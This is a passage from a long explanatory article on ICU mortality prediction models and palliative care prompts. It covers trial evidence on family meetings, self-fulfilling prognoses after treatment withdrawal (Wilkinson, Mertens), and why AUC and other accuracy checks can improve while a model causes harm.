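PONDER-ICU measured hospital care and survival, so it does not show whether the nudges helped relatives. The most detailed evidence on families, from a 2016 trial in four American medical ICUs, is discouraging.

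The researchers enrolled 256 patients who had needed a ventilator for at least a week and whom doctors did not expect to die or come off it within three days. Half the families were to have at least two meetings, ten days apart, with a palliative care doctor and a nurse practitioner. The other half had only the ICU team's usual meetings. Both groups received a brochure about prolonged critical illness.

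The trial enrolled patients based on their time on a ventilator, but the palliative team used a mortality model to prepare for meetings. The team looked at the ProVent 14 score's estimate of the patient's risk of dying within a year, along with the ICU doctors' opinions. The average estimate in the intervention group was 59%. The team discussed prognosis at every first meeting.

Three months later, the researchers interviewed 312 of the 365 relatives who had been making decisions for the patients.

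| Relatives' symptoms after three months | Palliative-led meetings | Usual care | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression (0 to 42) | 12.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 (−0.9 to 2.6) |
| Post-traumatic stress (0 to 88) | 25.9 | 21.3 | 4.6 (0.01 to 9.10) |

Higher scores mean worse symptoms. The smallest difference that matters to people on the anxiety and depression scale is about 1.5 points, and the interval rules out an improvement of that size. The trial is therefore good evidence that these meetings did not usefully reduce anxiety and depression.

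The evidence that the meetings increased post-traumatic stress is much weaker. The p-value was 0.0495, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and post-traumatic stress was one of many secondary outcomes. When the researchers adjusted for hospital and relatives' characteristics, the p-value rose slightly above the cut-off. Scores were high enough to suggest a disorder in 34% of relatives after the meetings and 25% with usual care, a difference that chance could also explain.

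The meetings may have failed to help for several reasons. Families in the usual-care group already rated their satisfaction at 84 out of 100 on average, which left little room for improvement. ICU doctors attended only 9% of the first meetings and 3% of the second, so relatives may have heard one account from the palliative team and another from the doctors who treated the patient every day. The researchers also thought that another discussion of prognosis could further upset a distressed family that already had enough information.

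The trial investigators concluded that the results do not support routine or mandatory palliative-led discussions for every such family. This caution applies directly to automatic prompts, which are designed to make such discussions routine. However, the trial tested a couple of structured meetings, without the symptom control and regular visits that a full palliative service provides. Most ICU doctors in the trial did not take part in the meetings, whereas the ICU doctor did take part in the meeting with Keller's daughter.

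Meetings have helped families in other circumstances. *Guiding intensive care physicians' communication and behavior towards bereaved relatives* describes an earlier French trial in which staff held a planned conference with relatives before the patient died and gave them a bereavement pamphlet. Three months after the death, 45% of these relatives had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% of those who received usual care. The French families were preparing for a death that staff already expected, while the American families faced weeks of uncertainty. A mortality model with a threshold of 50% will flag many patients whose families face similar uncertainty.

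The same paper describes a cluster-randomised trial that trained ICU clinicians and gave them feedback on their care of the dying. The trial found no improvement in the quality of dying and no change in the time before staff withdrew treatment. *Improving hospital-based end of life care processes and outcomes* reports that when older hospital patients planned their care with a trained facilitator, staff followed their wishes more often, and both patients and carers had less stress, anxiety and depression. However, most ICU patients cannot take part in such planning.

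Trials of this kind cannot hide the intervention from the people who receive it. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* reviewed 13 such trials, including SUPPORT, and found that families and clinicians knew the group assignments in all of them. Relatives might report feeling better because they know they received extra support, which makes the lack of benefit in the 2016 trial more convincing.

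### Deaths in the trials

None of the trials showed a clear change in survival, but most of them measured it imprecisely.

| Trial | Use of a mortality model | Deaths measured | Intervention | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative-led family meetings (2016) | Estimate for the palliative team | In hospital | 38% | 40% |
| Ma and colleagues | None | In hospital | 22.6% | 29.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | None | Within 30 days | 35.1% | 36.3% |
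| Default-order trial | None | In hospital | 4.7% | 4.2% |

In PONDER-ICU, 35.7% of all patients died in hospital, with no significant difference between any of the groups.

The two results from Ma and colleagues show why hospital deaths are a poor measure of survival. Hospital mortality was seven percentage points lower with early consultation, but 30-day mortality was almost the same. Many more patients in the early consultation group had gone to hospice, where their deaths did not count as hospital deaths. With about 100 patients in each group, the 30-day result is also very uncertain, and is compatible with anything from roughly 12 more deaths per 100 patients to 14 fewer.

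The same problem may affect *Effects of hospital palliative care on health, length of stay*, an older meta-analysis covering ICUs and ordinary wards. It found 34% lower odds of dying in hospital with palliative care. Palliative care is unlikely to prevent that many deaths, but moving patients to a hospice or home before they die would also reduce deaths in hospital.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

A 2026 meta-analysis points in the other direction. It pooled seven American randomised trials, with 125,666 patients, in which software searched electronic records for people who might need palliative care. The criteria varied between trials, such as age and diagnosis, length of ICU stay, or a high score for unmet needs. The results therefore apply to automatic identification in general, and only partly to mortality models.

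| Outcome | Trials | Patients or relatives | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care consultation | 5 | 26,701 | 2.67 |
| DNR documentation | 2 | 15,898 | 1.22 |
| Hospice use | 2 | 99,101 | 0.97 (p = 0.05) |
| Death in hospital | 2 | Not stated here | 1.13 (p = 0.05) |

Consultations rose more in patients with cancer (5.31) than in others (2.19). The meta-analysis found no significant change in ICU admissions, readmissions or length of stay. Relatives' depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress did not change significantly, nor did the share of patients whose care matched their goals. But these results came from only two trials with 262 participants, too few to detect a modest benefit or harm reliably.

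A risk ratio of 1.13 means deaths in hospital were 13% more common in the groups with automatic identification. If 42 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died there, that is between five and six more deaths per 1,000. The p-value of 0.05 is borderline, so chance could reasonably explain the difference.

#### Crude and adjusted death rates

The default-order trial is probably one of the two trials pooled for the mortality figure, because it reported hospital deaths and its design matches one in the meta-analysis. Its raw death rates of 4.7% and 4.2% give a risk ratio of 1.12 with a p-value of about 0.06, which is very close to the pooled result.

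After adjustment, however, the trial's own analysis pointed towards fewer deaths. The odds of dying in hospital were 14% lower with default orders, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 8% higher. Raw rates can mislead in a stepped-wedge trial because hospitals spend different amounts of time in each group. In this invented example, the default order has no effect on deaths at either hospital:

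| | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with default order |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, which switches late | 24 of 800 (3%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Hospital B, which switches early | 12 of 200 (6%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Both hospitals | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) | 54 of 1,000 (5.4%) |

The default order appears to raise mortality by half only because the hospital with sicker patients used it for longer. If the meta-analysis pooled raw counts, this imbalance could explain some or all of its mortality result. The adjusted result does not prove that default orders are safe, because its upper limit allows about three additional deaths per 1,000 patients.

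### Earlier deaths or avoidable deaths

If the increase is real, it has two main possible explanations. The meta-analysis favours the more reassuring one, that doctors recognised dying patients sooner and more of them received comfort care. Some people would then have died in hospital instead of at home or in a nursing home a few weeks later, after more treatment. The number of deaths over six months would stay the same.

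Some of the additional deaths may instead have been avoidable. A prompt might have led doctors and families to limit treatment for patients who would otherwise have recovered. The meta-analysis cites the rise in DNR documentation as support for its interpretation, but DNR documentation would rise under either explanation.

In the default-order trial, more patients left for hospice, which should have reduced deaths in hospital. A real increase in those deaths would therefore need another cause, such as patients dying soon after a change to comfort care, before anyone could arrange a transfer. That could happen under either explanation, so the effect on hospice discharges also leaves the question open.

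Researchers could begin by following every patient for six months, wherever the patient died. The six-month figures below are invented:

| Deaths per 1,000 patients | In hospital | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 42 | 200 |
| Prompts, if deaths only happen earlier | 47 | 200 |
| Prompts, if the additional deaths are avoidable | 47 | 205 |

A trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to detect a difference between 200 and 205 deaths per 1,000 with the usual 80% power, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. A trial limited to ventilated patients could be smaller if prompts affected a larger share of their deaths.

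A measure that also counts how much time patients lose would help. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023), the registration of Penn's trial for inpatients at high risk of dying within six months, lists hospital-free days through six months as the main outcome. Researchers usually count these as days alive and out of hospital. A death on day 10 lowers the count by at most 30 days if the patient would otherwise have died on day 40, but by about 160 if the patient would otherwise have gone home on day 20 and survived.

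Researchers also need to examine each death that followed a decision to limit treatment. They would need to know when staff made the decision, how the patient was responding to treatment at the time, and whether a prompt or a predicted risk came up in the discussion. Specialists who did not know the outcome or the prediction could then judge the patient's chance of recovery. Such information is missing even where withdrawal is common. *Advancing palliative care in cardiac arrest and cardiogenic shock* reports that palliative care consultations are associated with more do-not-resuscitate orders and more withdrawal of treatment after cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly pumps too little blood. It also notes that nobody has studied the outcomes that matter most to these patients and their caregivers.

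Anyone interpreting survival data would still need to consider patients' wishes. Keller might have survived with more treatment but needed permanent nursing care, which she had always dreaded. If she had understood this and refused further treatment, her death would have been medically avoidable but consistent with her choice. Stopping treatment would be much harder to defend if her daughter had agreed to it only because a screen showed a 70% risk of death.

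## What a self-fulfilling prediction is, and when it does harm

If Keller's doctors had removed her ventilator because of the 70% risk, the prediction would have helped cause her death. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail leads customers to withdraw their savings, and the bank then fails. Merton was describing predictions that were false when they were made. It is harder to tell whether a prediction of death in intensive care was false in this sense, because the patient might have died anyway.

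### The definition and its neighbours

A prediction of death is self-fulfilling if someone acts on it and the action raises the patient's chance of dying. Removing the ventilator would have raised Keller's chance of dying from 70% to nearly 100%. Denying a patient a new treatment can have the same effect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A patient there with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a predicted survival of 9%, doesn't get ECMO and dies.

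Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, gives four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: someone must find the prediction credible, they must use it, that use must be able to change the outcome, and the predicted outcome must then happen. The process can stop at any step. When the Missouri doctors ignored their alerts, the predictions could not affect anyone's care. Sometimes doctors remove a ventilator from a patient they expect to die, and the patient breathes without it. The doctors then learn that the prediction was wrong.

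Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has to believe a prediction for it to be self-fulfilling. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, considers only cases in which people react to a belief they formed from the prediction. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, also include predictions that a computer uses automatically. Their account suits prompting systems better, since a default order can bring a palliative team to the bedside before any doctor has read the score.

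If a definite prediction that a patient will die changes nothing, it is simply right or wrong depending on whether she dies. A predicted 70% risk of death can't be judged this way, because it is compatible with either outcome.

A prediction can also defeat itself. In a classic example that Harel repeats, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, so farmers plant other crops and the glut never comes. In Balcarcel and colleagues' hospital version, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure does not fall that far. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk, although acting on its prediction may have saved the patient. A mortality score can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, because one doctor might respond to Keller's 70% by treating her more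 intensively and another by suggesting that treatment should stop.

### Four patients

Four hypothetical women are on ventilators. Each woman's doctors predict that she will die within 30 days even with full treatment. They withdraw treatment because of this prediction, and she dies the same day.

| Patient | What continued treatment would have brought | Self-fulfilling? | Mistaken? | Harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
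| Adler | Death within hours | Depends on the definition | No | Probably not |
| Brandt | Recovery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costa | Survival in a state she had said she would refuse | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Duval | Survival with a severe disability, when nobody knew her wishes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The prediction about Adler was self-fulfilling under only one of the two main accounts of such predictions in intensive care. In 2009 Dominic Wilkinson, an Oxford ethicist and intensive care doctor for newborns, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that independently increases the probability of the outcome. Adler was certain to die within 30 days, so strictly speaking the prediction could not have increased that probability. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, would count it as self-fulfilling because the withdrawal determined how she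 died. They call such a prediction "operative", and one that changes the outcome "transformative". Mertens compares the operative kind to a fatal blow in a boxing match. The blow still causes the death even if the boxer would soon have collapsed from heart failure.

Adler's doctors could not have known which kind of prediction they had made. On the evidence available, she had some chance of surviving, and withdrawal removed it. She lost a few hours at most and may have avoided some discomfort, but those hours could have mattered if a relative was coming to say goodbye.

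Brandt lost the rest of her life, but her doctors may still have made a reasonable decision, because doctors can read good evidence carefully and still be wrong about one patient. Some real patients have nearly died in the same way. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of decisions after severe brain injury, cites patients who survived and recovered well after staff delayed withdrawing treatment so that they could arrange organ donation.

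Costa's doctors were wrong that her death was unavoidable, but their decision spared her a life she had said she would refuse. This was luck, because they had not based the decision on her wishes. To decide properly, they needed to predict her disability and compare it with what she had said. Much research on coma obscures the difference between predicting death and predicting disability, because it counts death and lasting unconsciousness together as a "poor outcome". If Costa would have remained unconscious, such a study would have recorded a prediction of poor outcome as correct. She might also have changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care changed over time.

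Whether Duval was harmed depends on how she would have valued life with her disability. Her relatives could have guessed, but surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would want. She may have lost years she would have enjoyed, though nobody can establish this. The doctors' prediction that she would die let them avoid asking what kind of life she would have accepted.

All four medical records show a prediction of death followed by a death. A hospital that counted correct predictions would count four.

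### Wilkinson's argument

A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the patient's chance of survival if it continues. Wilkinson argues that hospital records cannot directly provide this, because many patients die after doctors withdraw treatment, and doctors withdraw it partly because they expect the patient to die. A condition may therefore have a high death rate because it is lethal, because doctors believe it is, or both.

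He considers several ways to find the true death rate and sees a difficulty with each:

- Researchers can hide the results of a new test from the treating doctors. In one review of tests for coma after oxygen loss, only 6 of 17 studies did so. Even then, the doctors may withdraw treatment because of other signs that tend to accompany a bad result.
- Doctors can continue treatment for everyone in a study. This would prolong the deaths of many patients and override the wishes of some.
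- Researchers can look at the first patients with a condition, whom doctors treated before they had formed expectations about it. Treatment has usually changed since then.
- Statisticians can adjust for the decision to limit treatment, but they cannot adjust for things that doctors noticed and never recorded.
- Researchers can follow patients whose treatment continued despite a poor prognosis. Wilkinson considers this group extremely important, but its members may be younger or fitter than the rest, and doctors may have limited some of their treatment too.

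For Wilkinson, the most obvious moral problem is that patients die who would have lived. He also worries about honesty. Parents expecting a baby at 22 or 23 weeks of pregnancy may hear that no baby born so early has survived, even though doctors had limited those babies' treatment. The parents would reasonably take this as the chance of survival with full treatment. Wilkinson therefore wants doctors to distinguish survival with continued treatment from survival among patients whose treatment was limited.

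Doctors may also feel responsible for a death that their prediction helped to cause. Wilkinson replies that what a doctor should do on the available evidence can differ from what would be best if the doctor knew everything. Brandt's doctors may have made the right decision on the evidence they had, even if full knowledge would have shown it to be wrong.

His central argument is that some self-fulfilling predictions are inevitable and acceptable. It has five steps:

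1. Doctors can rarely be certain that a patient will die despite full treatment.
2. Almost everyone dies after doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment.
3. If doctors withdraw treatment from a group of patients because of an uncertain prediction of death, more of the group will die.
4. Withdrawal can still be right, because of the patients' wishes, the burdens of treatment or the fair use of scarce resources.
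5. A self-fulfilling prediction therefore does not, by itself, make withdrawal wrong.

Wilkinson illustrates this with patients who have a 1% chance of survival if long and unpleasant treatment continues. If only 10% of families choose to continue, the group's survival falls to 0.1%, or one patient in 1,000 instead of ten. He sees nothing inherently wrong with this, because the families have made a reasonable choice under uncertainty.

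Self-fulfilment is inevitable only once doctors withdraw treatment under uncertainty, and a prediction alone does not commit them to withdrawing it. Keller's doctor, for example, had the same 70% estimate when everyone agreed on five more days of treatment. The argument also does not settle which withdrawals are justified, because that depends on the fourth step.

#### Putting values on the outcomes

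Wilkinson uses a calculation to show how withdrawing treatment could be justified. Immediate death has a value of 0, survival without impairment 1, survival with severe impairment −0.5, and death after a long hospital stay −0.3. If the last two outcomes each have a 10% chance, withdrawal is the better choice whenever the chance of unimpaired survival is below 8%.

The same values give a disturbing result for 100 patients with Keller's risk. Suppose that with full treatment 20 would survive unimpaired, 10 would survive with severe impairment and 70 would die after a long stay. The average value of continuing is:

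(20 × 1 − 10 × 0.5 − 70 × 0.3) ÷ 100 = −0.06

This favours withdrawal. But if the model was trained on records in which some patients who died after withdrawal could have survived with treatment, the true numbers might be 25, 10 and 65. The average would then be +0.005, which slightly favours treatment. With the original numbers, changing the value of a prolonged death from −0.3 to −0.2 would also make the average favour treatment.

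Wilkinson accepts that self-fulfilling predictions make rational decisions harder. In this example, an error of five patients in 100 is enough to change the decision. His defence of withdrawal is therefore strong for patients who will almost certainly die but much weaker at a risk like Keller's.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

Mertens and colleagues agree that withdrawing treatment after a poor prognosis can be highly reasonable. They are concerned with what researchers can learn afterwards, particularly about tests for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest.

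If a test predicts recovery, treatment normally continues, and the doctors find out if the test was wrong. If it predicts a poor outcome and they withdraw treatment, the patient dies whether the test was right or wrong. The doctors learn the same thing from Adler's death as from Brandt's. Even if every patient in a study were like Adler, the researchers could not prove it. Mertens and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to question studies that report no false predictions of a poor outcome.

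Hidden mistakes can also spread from an old test to a new one, even if the treating doctors never see the new test's results. Suppose the old test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for Brandt, and she dies after her doctors withdraw treatment. A new test that repeats the mistake will look correct, while a better test that predicts her recovery will look wrong.

The new test can influence treatment more directly if the doctors see its results. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping research results from the treating doctors. Withholding results is sometimes difficult, because a brain recording made for research may also reveal seizures that need treatment. Once a test is in routine use, its hidden mistakes enter the records that developers use to refine it. A machine-learning model trained on those records may repeat the earlier judgments, including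 the wrong ones.

Doctors' experience can mislead them in the same way. They meet patients who survive with devastating disabilities after a hopeful prognosis, but they never see the recovery Brandt would have made. Mertens and colleagues suggest that this could gradually make doctors more pessimistic. This is plausible, but they do not measure the size of the effect.

The most direct check would be to continue treatment after a poor prognosis and see what happens. Mertens and colleagues reject this as a general solution because it would sacrifice some patients' interests to research. They ask researchers to do the following instead:

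- estimate how often the old test was wrong, with an adjustment for withdrawals, before using it to judge a new one
- keep research results from treating doctors where possible, and remove from the study any patient whose care those results influenced
- avoid training models on outcomes that existing tests have influenced, or state the problem clearly

They also recommend working with hospitals in countries where withdrawal is rare, while allowing for differences in the quality of care.

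Developers of mortality models would find it especially hard to avoid outcomes affected by decisions to limit treatment. Most ICU deaths in wealthy countries follow such a decision, so excluding them all would leave few deaths for a model to learn from, and those would not be typical.

#### Later replies

In 2024, Mertens criticised Wilkinson for describing these predictions as "self-reinforcing". She argued that the word obscures how doctors who withdraw treatment from someone like Adler replace one way of dying with another. In her view, doctors are not necessarily at fault for a hidden mistake, because they often have to decide while knowing that a prediction may be wrong. But once they know that such mistakes stay hidden, they are responsible for taking this into account when they judge their own accuracy.

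In 2026, Wilkinson, Prince and colleagues warned that AI could make the problem worse, increasingly so as its use spreads, by learning from the outcomes of its own predictions. They suggested giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking separately at patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction. They acknowledged that the first measure might only make AI's predictions no more self-fulfilling than doctors'. It would also require hospitals to record why they stopped treatment.

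### The opposite error

Doctors can also err by continuing treatment that the patient would not have wanted. Keeping Costa alive would have avoided a self-fulfilling prediction, but it would have given her a life she had refused. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes cardiac arrest patients whose treatment continued despite poor test results. They left hospital in a coma or awake without signs of awareness, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries. The hospital had usually observed patients for at least seven days before considering withdrawing treatment, so this result offers little reassurance about predictions made on the first or second day.

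To avoid every self-fulfilling prediction, a hospital would have to stop using uncertain predictions of death as a reason to limit treatment. Switching off its mortality model would not be enough, because doctors would still make their own predictions. The hospital would also have to override some patients' wishes. If Keller were awake and refused a ventilator because she had heard about the 70% risk, respecting her refusal would make the prediction self-fulfilling.

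The harm such a policy does depends on how likely the patients are to die even if treatment continues. The table extends Wilkinson's example to two groups of 1,000 patients. In each group, 900 families would decline further treatment, and all patients die if treatment stops.

| Among the 900 patients whose families would decline | 99% risk of death | 70% risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive if treatment continued | 9 | 270 |
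| Would die despite continued treatment | 891 | 630 |

In the first group, continuing treatment for everyone would save nine lives and impose a longer death on 891 people. In the second, it would save 270 lives, although some of the survivors might be in Costa's position. Fewer families would probably decline treatment at a 70% risk, which would reduce both numbers in that column.

Welie and ten Have (2014), in *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment*, argue that stopping treatment is usually the morally safer choice, particularly when the chance of real benefit is small compared with the chance of harm. That condition fits the first group well, but it does not obviously fit Keller, who has a 30% chance of survival and would accept going home with oxygen.

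Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, proposes a way to reduce both errors after severe brain injury. Early on, a patient often depends on a ventilator and will die quickly without it. Later she may breathe unaided and survive for years in a state she would have hated. Families and doctors who fear this sometimes stop treatment while she still depends on the ventilator, before the prognosis is clear. Graham would begin with full treatment whenever the prognosis is uncertain and the patient's wishes are unknown. If it later became clear that she would not recover to a level she would accept, doctors would withdraw treatment, including tube feeding. Families would then no longer have to decide early to spare her years in that state.

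This would have given Brandt time to recover and Duval's family time to work out what she would have wanted. But patients may suffer during the additional days or weeks. In Graham's example, full treatment raises the chance of a good recovery from 10% to 25%. Whether that is worth the suffering depends on the patient's values, and some people would refuse even a short period of severe disability. Families may also find it harder to stop treatment later than not to start it.

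Keller's five-day trial of treatment follows similar reasoning. It gives her lungs and kidneys time to respond, and her daughter can still agree to stop if they don't. A trial like this depends on doctors being free to withdraw treatment later. Israel bans withdrawing continuous treatment, so a family there that agreed to a trial of ventilation could not count on being able to end it.

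## Why accuracy checks can miss the harm

When doctors stop treatment partly because a model predicts that the patient will die, the resulting death counts as a correct prediction. The model's measured accuracy can therefore stay high, or even improve, while patients die who would have recovered with continued treatment.

### Withdrawals in the training data

The problem begins before any hospital uses the model. Suppose a developer's records include 100 patients with an illness much like Keller's. Doctors withdrew treatment from 40 of them, and all 40 died. The other 60 received full treatment, and 30 survived. In total, 70 of the 100 died, so a model trained on these records will give the next such patient a 70% risk of death.

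The records don't show how many of the 40 would have lived if treatment had continued.

| Of the 40, number who would have survived with full treatment | Deaths per 100 if everyone had received it |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| 20, the same proportion as in the other 60 | 50 |
| All | 30 |

The risk of death with full treatment could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The range is 40 points wide because doctors withdrew treatment from 40% of the patients, and it would be just as wide with 100,000 records in the same proportions. Doctors probably withdrew treatment from the patients who were doing worst, which would put the true figure in the upper half of the range. But this assumes that the doctors' judgment was good, and hospitals often buy a model because they hope to improve on that judgment.

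Withdrawals can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. Suppose people over and under 80 have the same 50% risk of death with full treatment, but doctors withdraw treatment from 60% of the older group and 20% of the younger. If every patient whose treatment is withdrawn dies, the records will show 80% mortality in the older group and 60% in the younger. A model trained on these records will predict a higher risk of death for older patients, even though the whole difference comes from doctors' decisions to withdraw treatment.

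### The risk if treatment continues

An ordinary model estimates the risk of death under past practice, including past withdrawals. In van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, this is the risk "under current care". Keller's doctor needs a different number to decide about her ventilator, namely her risk of death if treatment continues. Where *X* stands for everything the model uses about a patient, the two quantities are:

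risk under past practice = P(death | *X*)

risk if treatment continues = P(death if treatment continued | *X*)

In the example, the first is 70% and the second is between 30% and 70%. The second is closely related to a patient's recovery potential, the chance of recovering if full treatment had continued.

Mistaking a patient's risk with treatment for her risk without it can make her look safer than she is. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model built to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have deprived them of the intensive treatment.

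Developers have three common ways of handling past treatment, and none of them reliably gives the risk if treatment continues.

Researchers can ignore treatment withdrawal and count every death alike. *Predicting 30-day mortality in intensive care unit patients*, which describes a model for stroke, did this because data protection law prevented the researchers from reviewing individual reports to count withdrawals. They repeated the analysis without the patients who met a published definition of withdrawal and got similar estimates. This is somewhat reassuring, but excluding patients causes another problem.

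Some developers exclude those patients. *Machine learning identifies ICU outcome predictors in a multicenter COVID-19 cohort* excluded 107 patients (8.3%) who had asked, personally or through a representative, to stop intensive care, 95 of whom died in the ICU. If the developer in the example excluded the 40 withdrawals, the model would predict a 50% risk, which is correct only if those 40 patients were no sicker than the other 60. Selecting patients by the treatment they received is common even in research meant to guide treatment. A review cited by van Geloven and colleagues found 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO. All of them included only people who had received it, although 11 had the stated aim of helping doctors decide whether to start it.

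The third way is to make treatment one of the model's inputs. A New Zealand model of heart disease shows the problem with this. It predicts a five-year risk of 15% for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, but 11% if the user changes the entry to "no tablets". Stopping the tablets would not protect her. The predicted risk drops because people who take them tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not otherwise include. An ICU model with an input for withdrawal of treatment would have the same weakness, because setting it to "no" would describe the kind of patient whose treatment doctors used to continue.

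Restricting an accuracy check to patients whose treatment continued can mislead for similar reasons. In one set of simulations in Keogh and van Geloven's *Prediction under interventions* (2023), checking "never treated" predictions only in people who had never received treatment shifted a standard accuracy measure by about five percentage points. The same restriction caused almost no error for "always treated" predictions.

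### Equally accurate models, different predictions

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tested how much these choices matter using records of 2,676 patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest at an American hospital. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 1,650 of them (61.7%), so nobody could know whether those patients would have woken up and left hospital alive. The researchers trained ten models that differed only in how they handled the withdrawals. Several used an expert panel's estimates of each patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment.

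On the patients whose outcome was known, all ten models had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93. The researchers then applied them to the patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, and counted how many had a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less, a cut-off that doctors often use when they consider withdrawal. Four of the ten models show the range:

| Handling of withdrawals in training | AUC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients at or below 1% |
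|---|---|---|
| Counted as patients who could not recover | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Left out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Given the outcome of the most similar patient who continued treatment | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Given the most optimistic of three expert estimates | 0.926 | 0.6% |

For 323 of the patients whose life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn, about one in five, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. One patient's predicted chance was above 70% in one model and below 5% in another. The models also ranked patients differently, so rescaling the percentages would not make them agree. A hospital comparing the ten AUCs would have no reason to prefer any of the models, though the choice could determine whether a family is told there is no hope.

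*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a related group of 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, brain recovery could not be observed because doctors had limited treatment or another fatal complication had occurred. The researchers trained one neural network only on the other 1,068 patients and a second that also had to match experts' estimates for the 1,429. The two networks had nearly the same AUC on known outcomes (0.882 and 0.884). But for the 1,429, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' average estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with five for the second.

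The second network came close to the experts partly by giving almost everybody a low chance of recovery, including patients who had recovered. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.407 on known outcomes, compared with 0.116 for the first network. A forecast of 50% for every patient would score 0.25. The AUC did not reflect this difference because it measures only ranking. The expert estimates are informed guesses, so the comparison can't show which network was closer to the truth for the 1,429 patients.

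### A harmful model can look more accurate

The treatment withdrawals discussed so far were in old records. Once a hospital uses a model to decide whom to treat, the model can cause new ones. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) worked out when this does harm that an accuracy check would miss.

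They consider a model that divides patients into two groups using a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows quickly. Their result depends on three definitions:

- A policy is a rule for deciding which patients receive a treatment. With the model in use, the rule is to treat patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold.
- A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital adopts that rule. This is a property of the model's measured accuracy, unlike the philosophers' definitions, which concern a prediction about one patient.
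- A model is harmful if the new rule gives either group worse outcomes than it had before.

They also assume that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that it now treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In each group, some patients survive and some die, both before and after the change.

Under these assumptions, treating only patients with a good prognosis is always self-fulfilling if the treatment never reduces either group's chance of survival. It is also harmful if the treatment was helping the patients who no longer receive it. Life support normally meets both conditions, so the result applies directly to an ICU that used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis.

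#### A worked example

An ICU gives full treatment to 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, and 90 of the low-risk and 30 of the high-risk patients survive. The ICU then adopts a mortality model that correctly predicts a 10% risk of death for the low-risk group and 70% for the high-risk group, and doctors begin to withdraw treatment from high-risk patients. Among the next 200 patients, who are just like the first 200, only two of the high-risk group survive.

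| | Full treatment for everyone | Withdrawal for high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients who die | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| High-risk patients who die | 70 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Sensitivity (deaths the model flagged) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 98 of 108 (90.7%) |
| Specificity (survivors it did not flag) | 90 of 120 (75%) | 90 of 92 (97.8%) |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 98% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.94 |

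Another 28 patients have died, and every measure of accuracy in the table has improved. With only two possible scores, the AUC is easy to calculate. Patients in the same group tie, and a tie counts as half, which gives:

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of deaths flagged − share of survivors flagged)

The AUC is ½ + ½ × (70/80 − 30/120), or 0.81, before the change and ½ + ½ × (98/108 − 2/92), or 0.94, after it. Each additional death moves a flagged patient from the survivors to the deaths. This raises the share of deaths that were flagged and lowers the share of survivors who were flagged, so the AUC can only go up.

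This argument applies regardless of how accurate the model was before the hospital adopted it. Even a model that ranked patients poorly would score better on accuracy checks if clinicians withdrew treatment from patients it had marked as high-risk. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 in some cases, and harm went undetected even with treatment effects of ordinary size.

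A rising AUC is not always a bad sign. Its meaning depends on whom the hospital treated before:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
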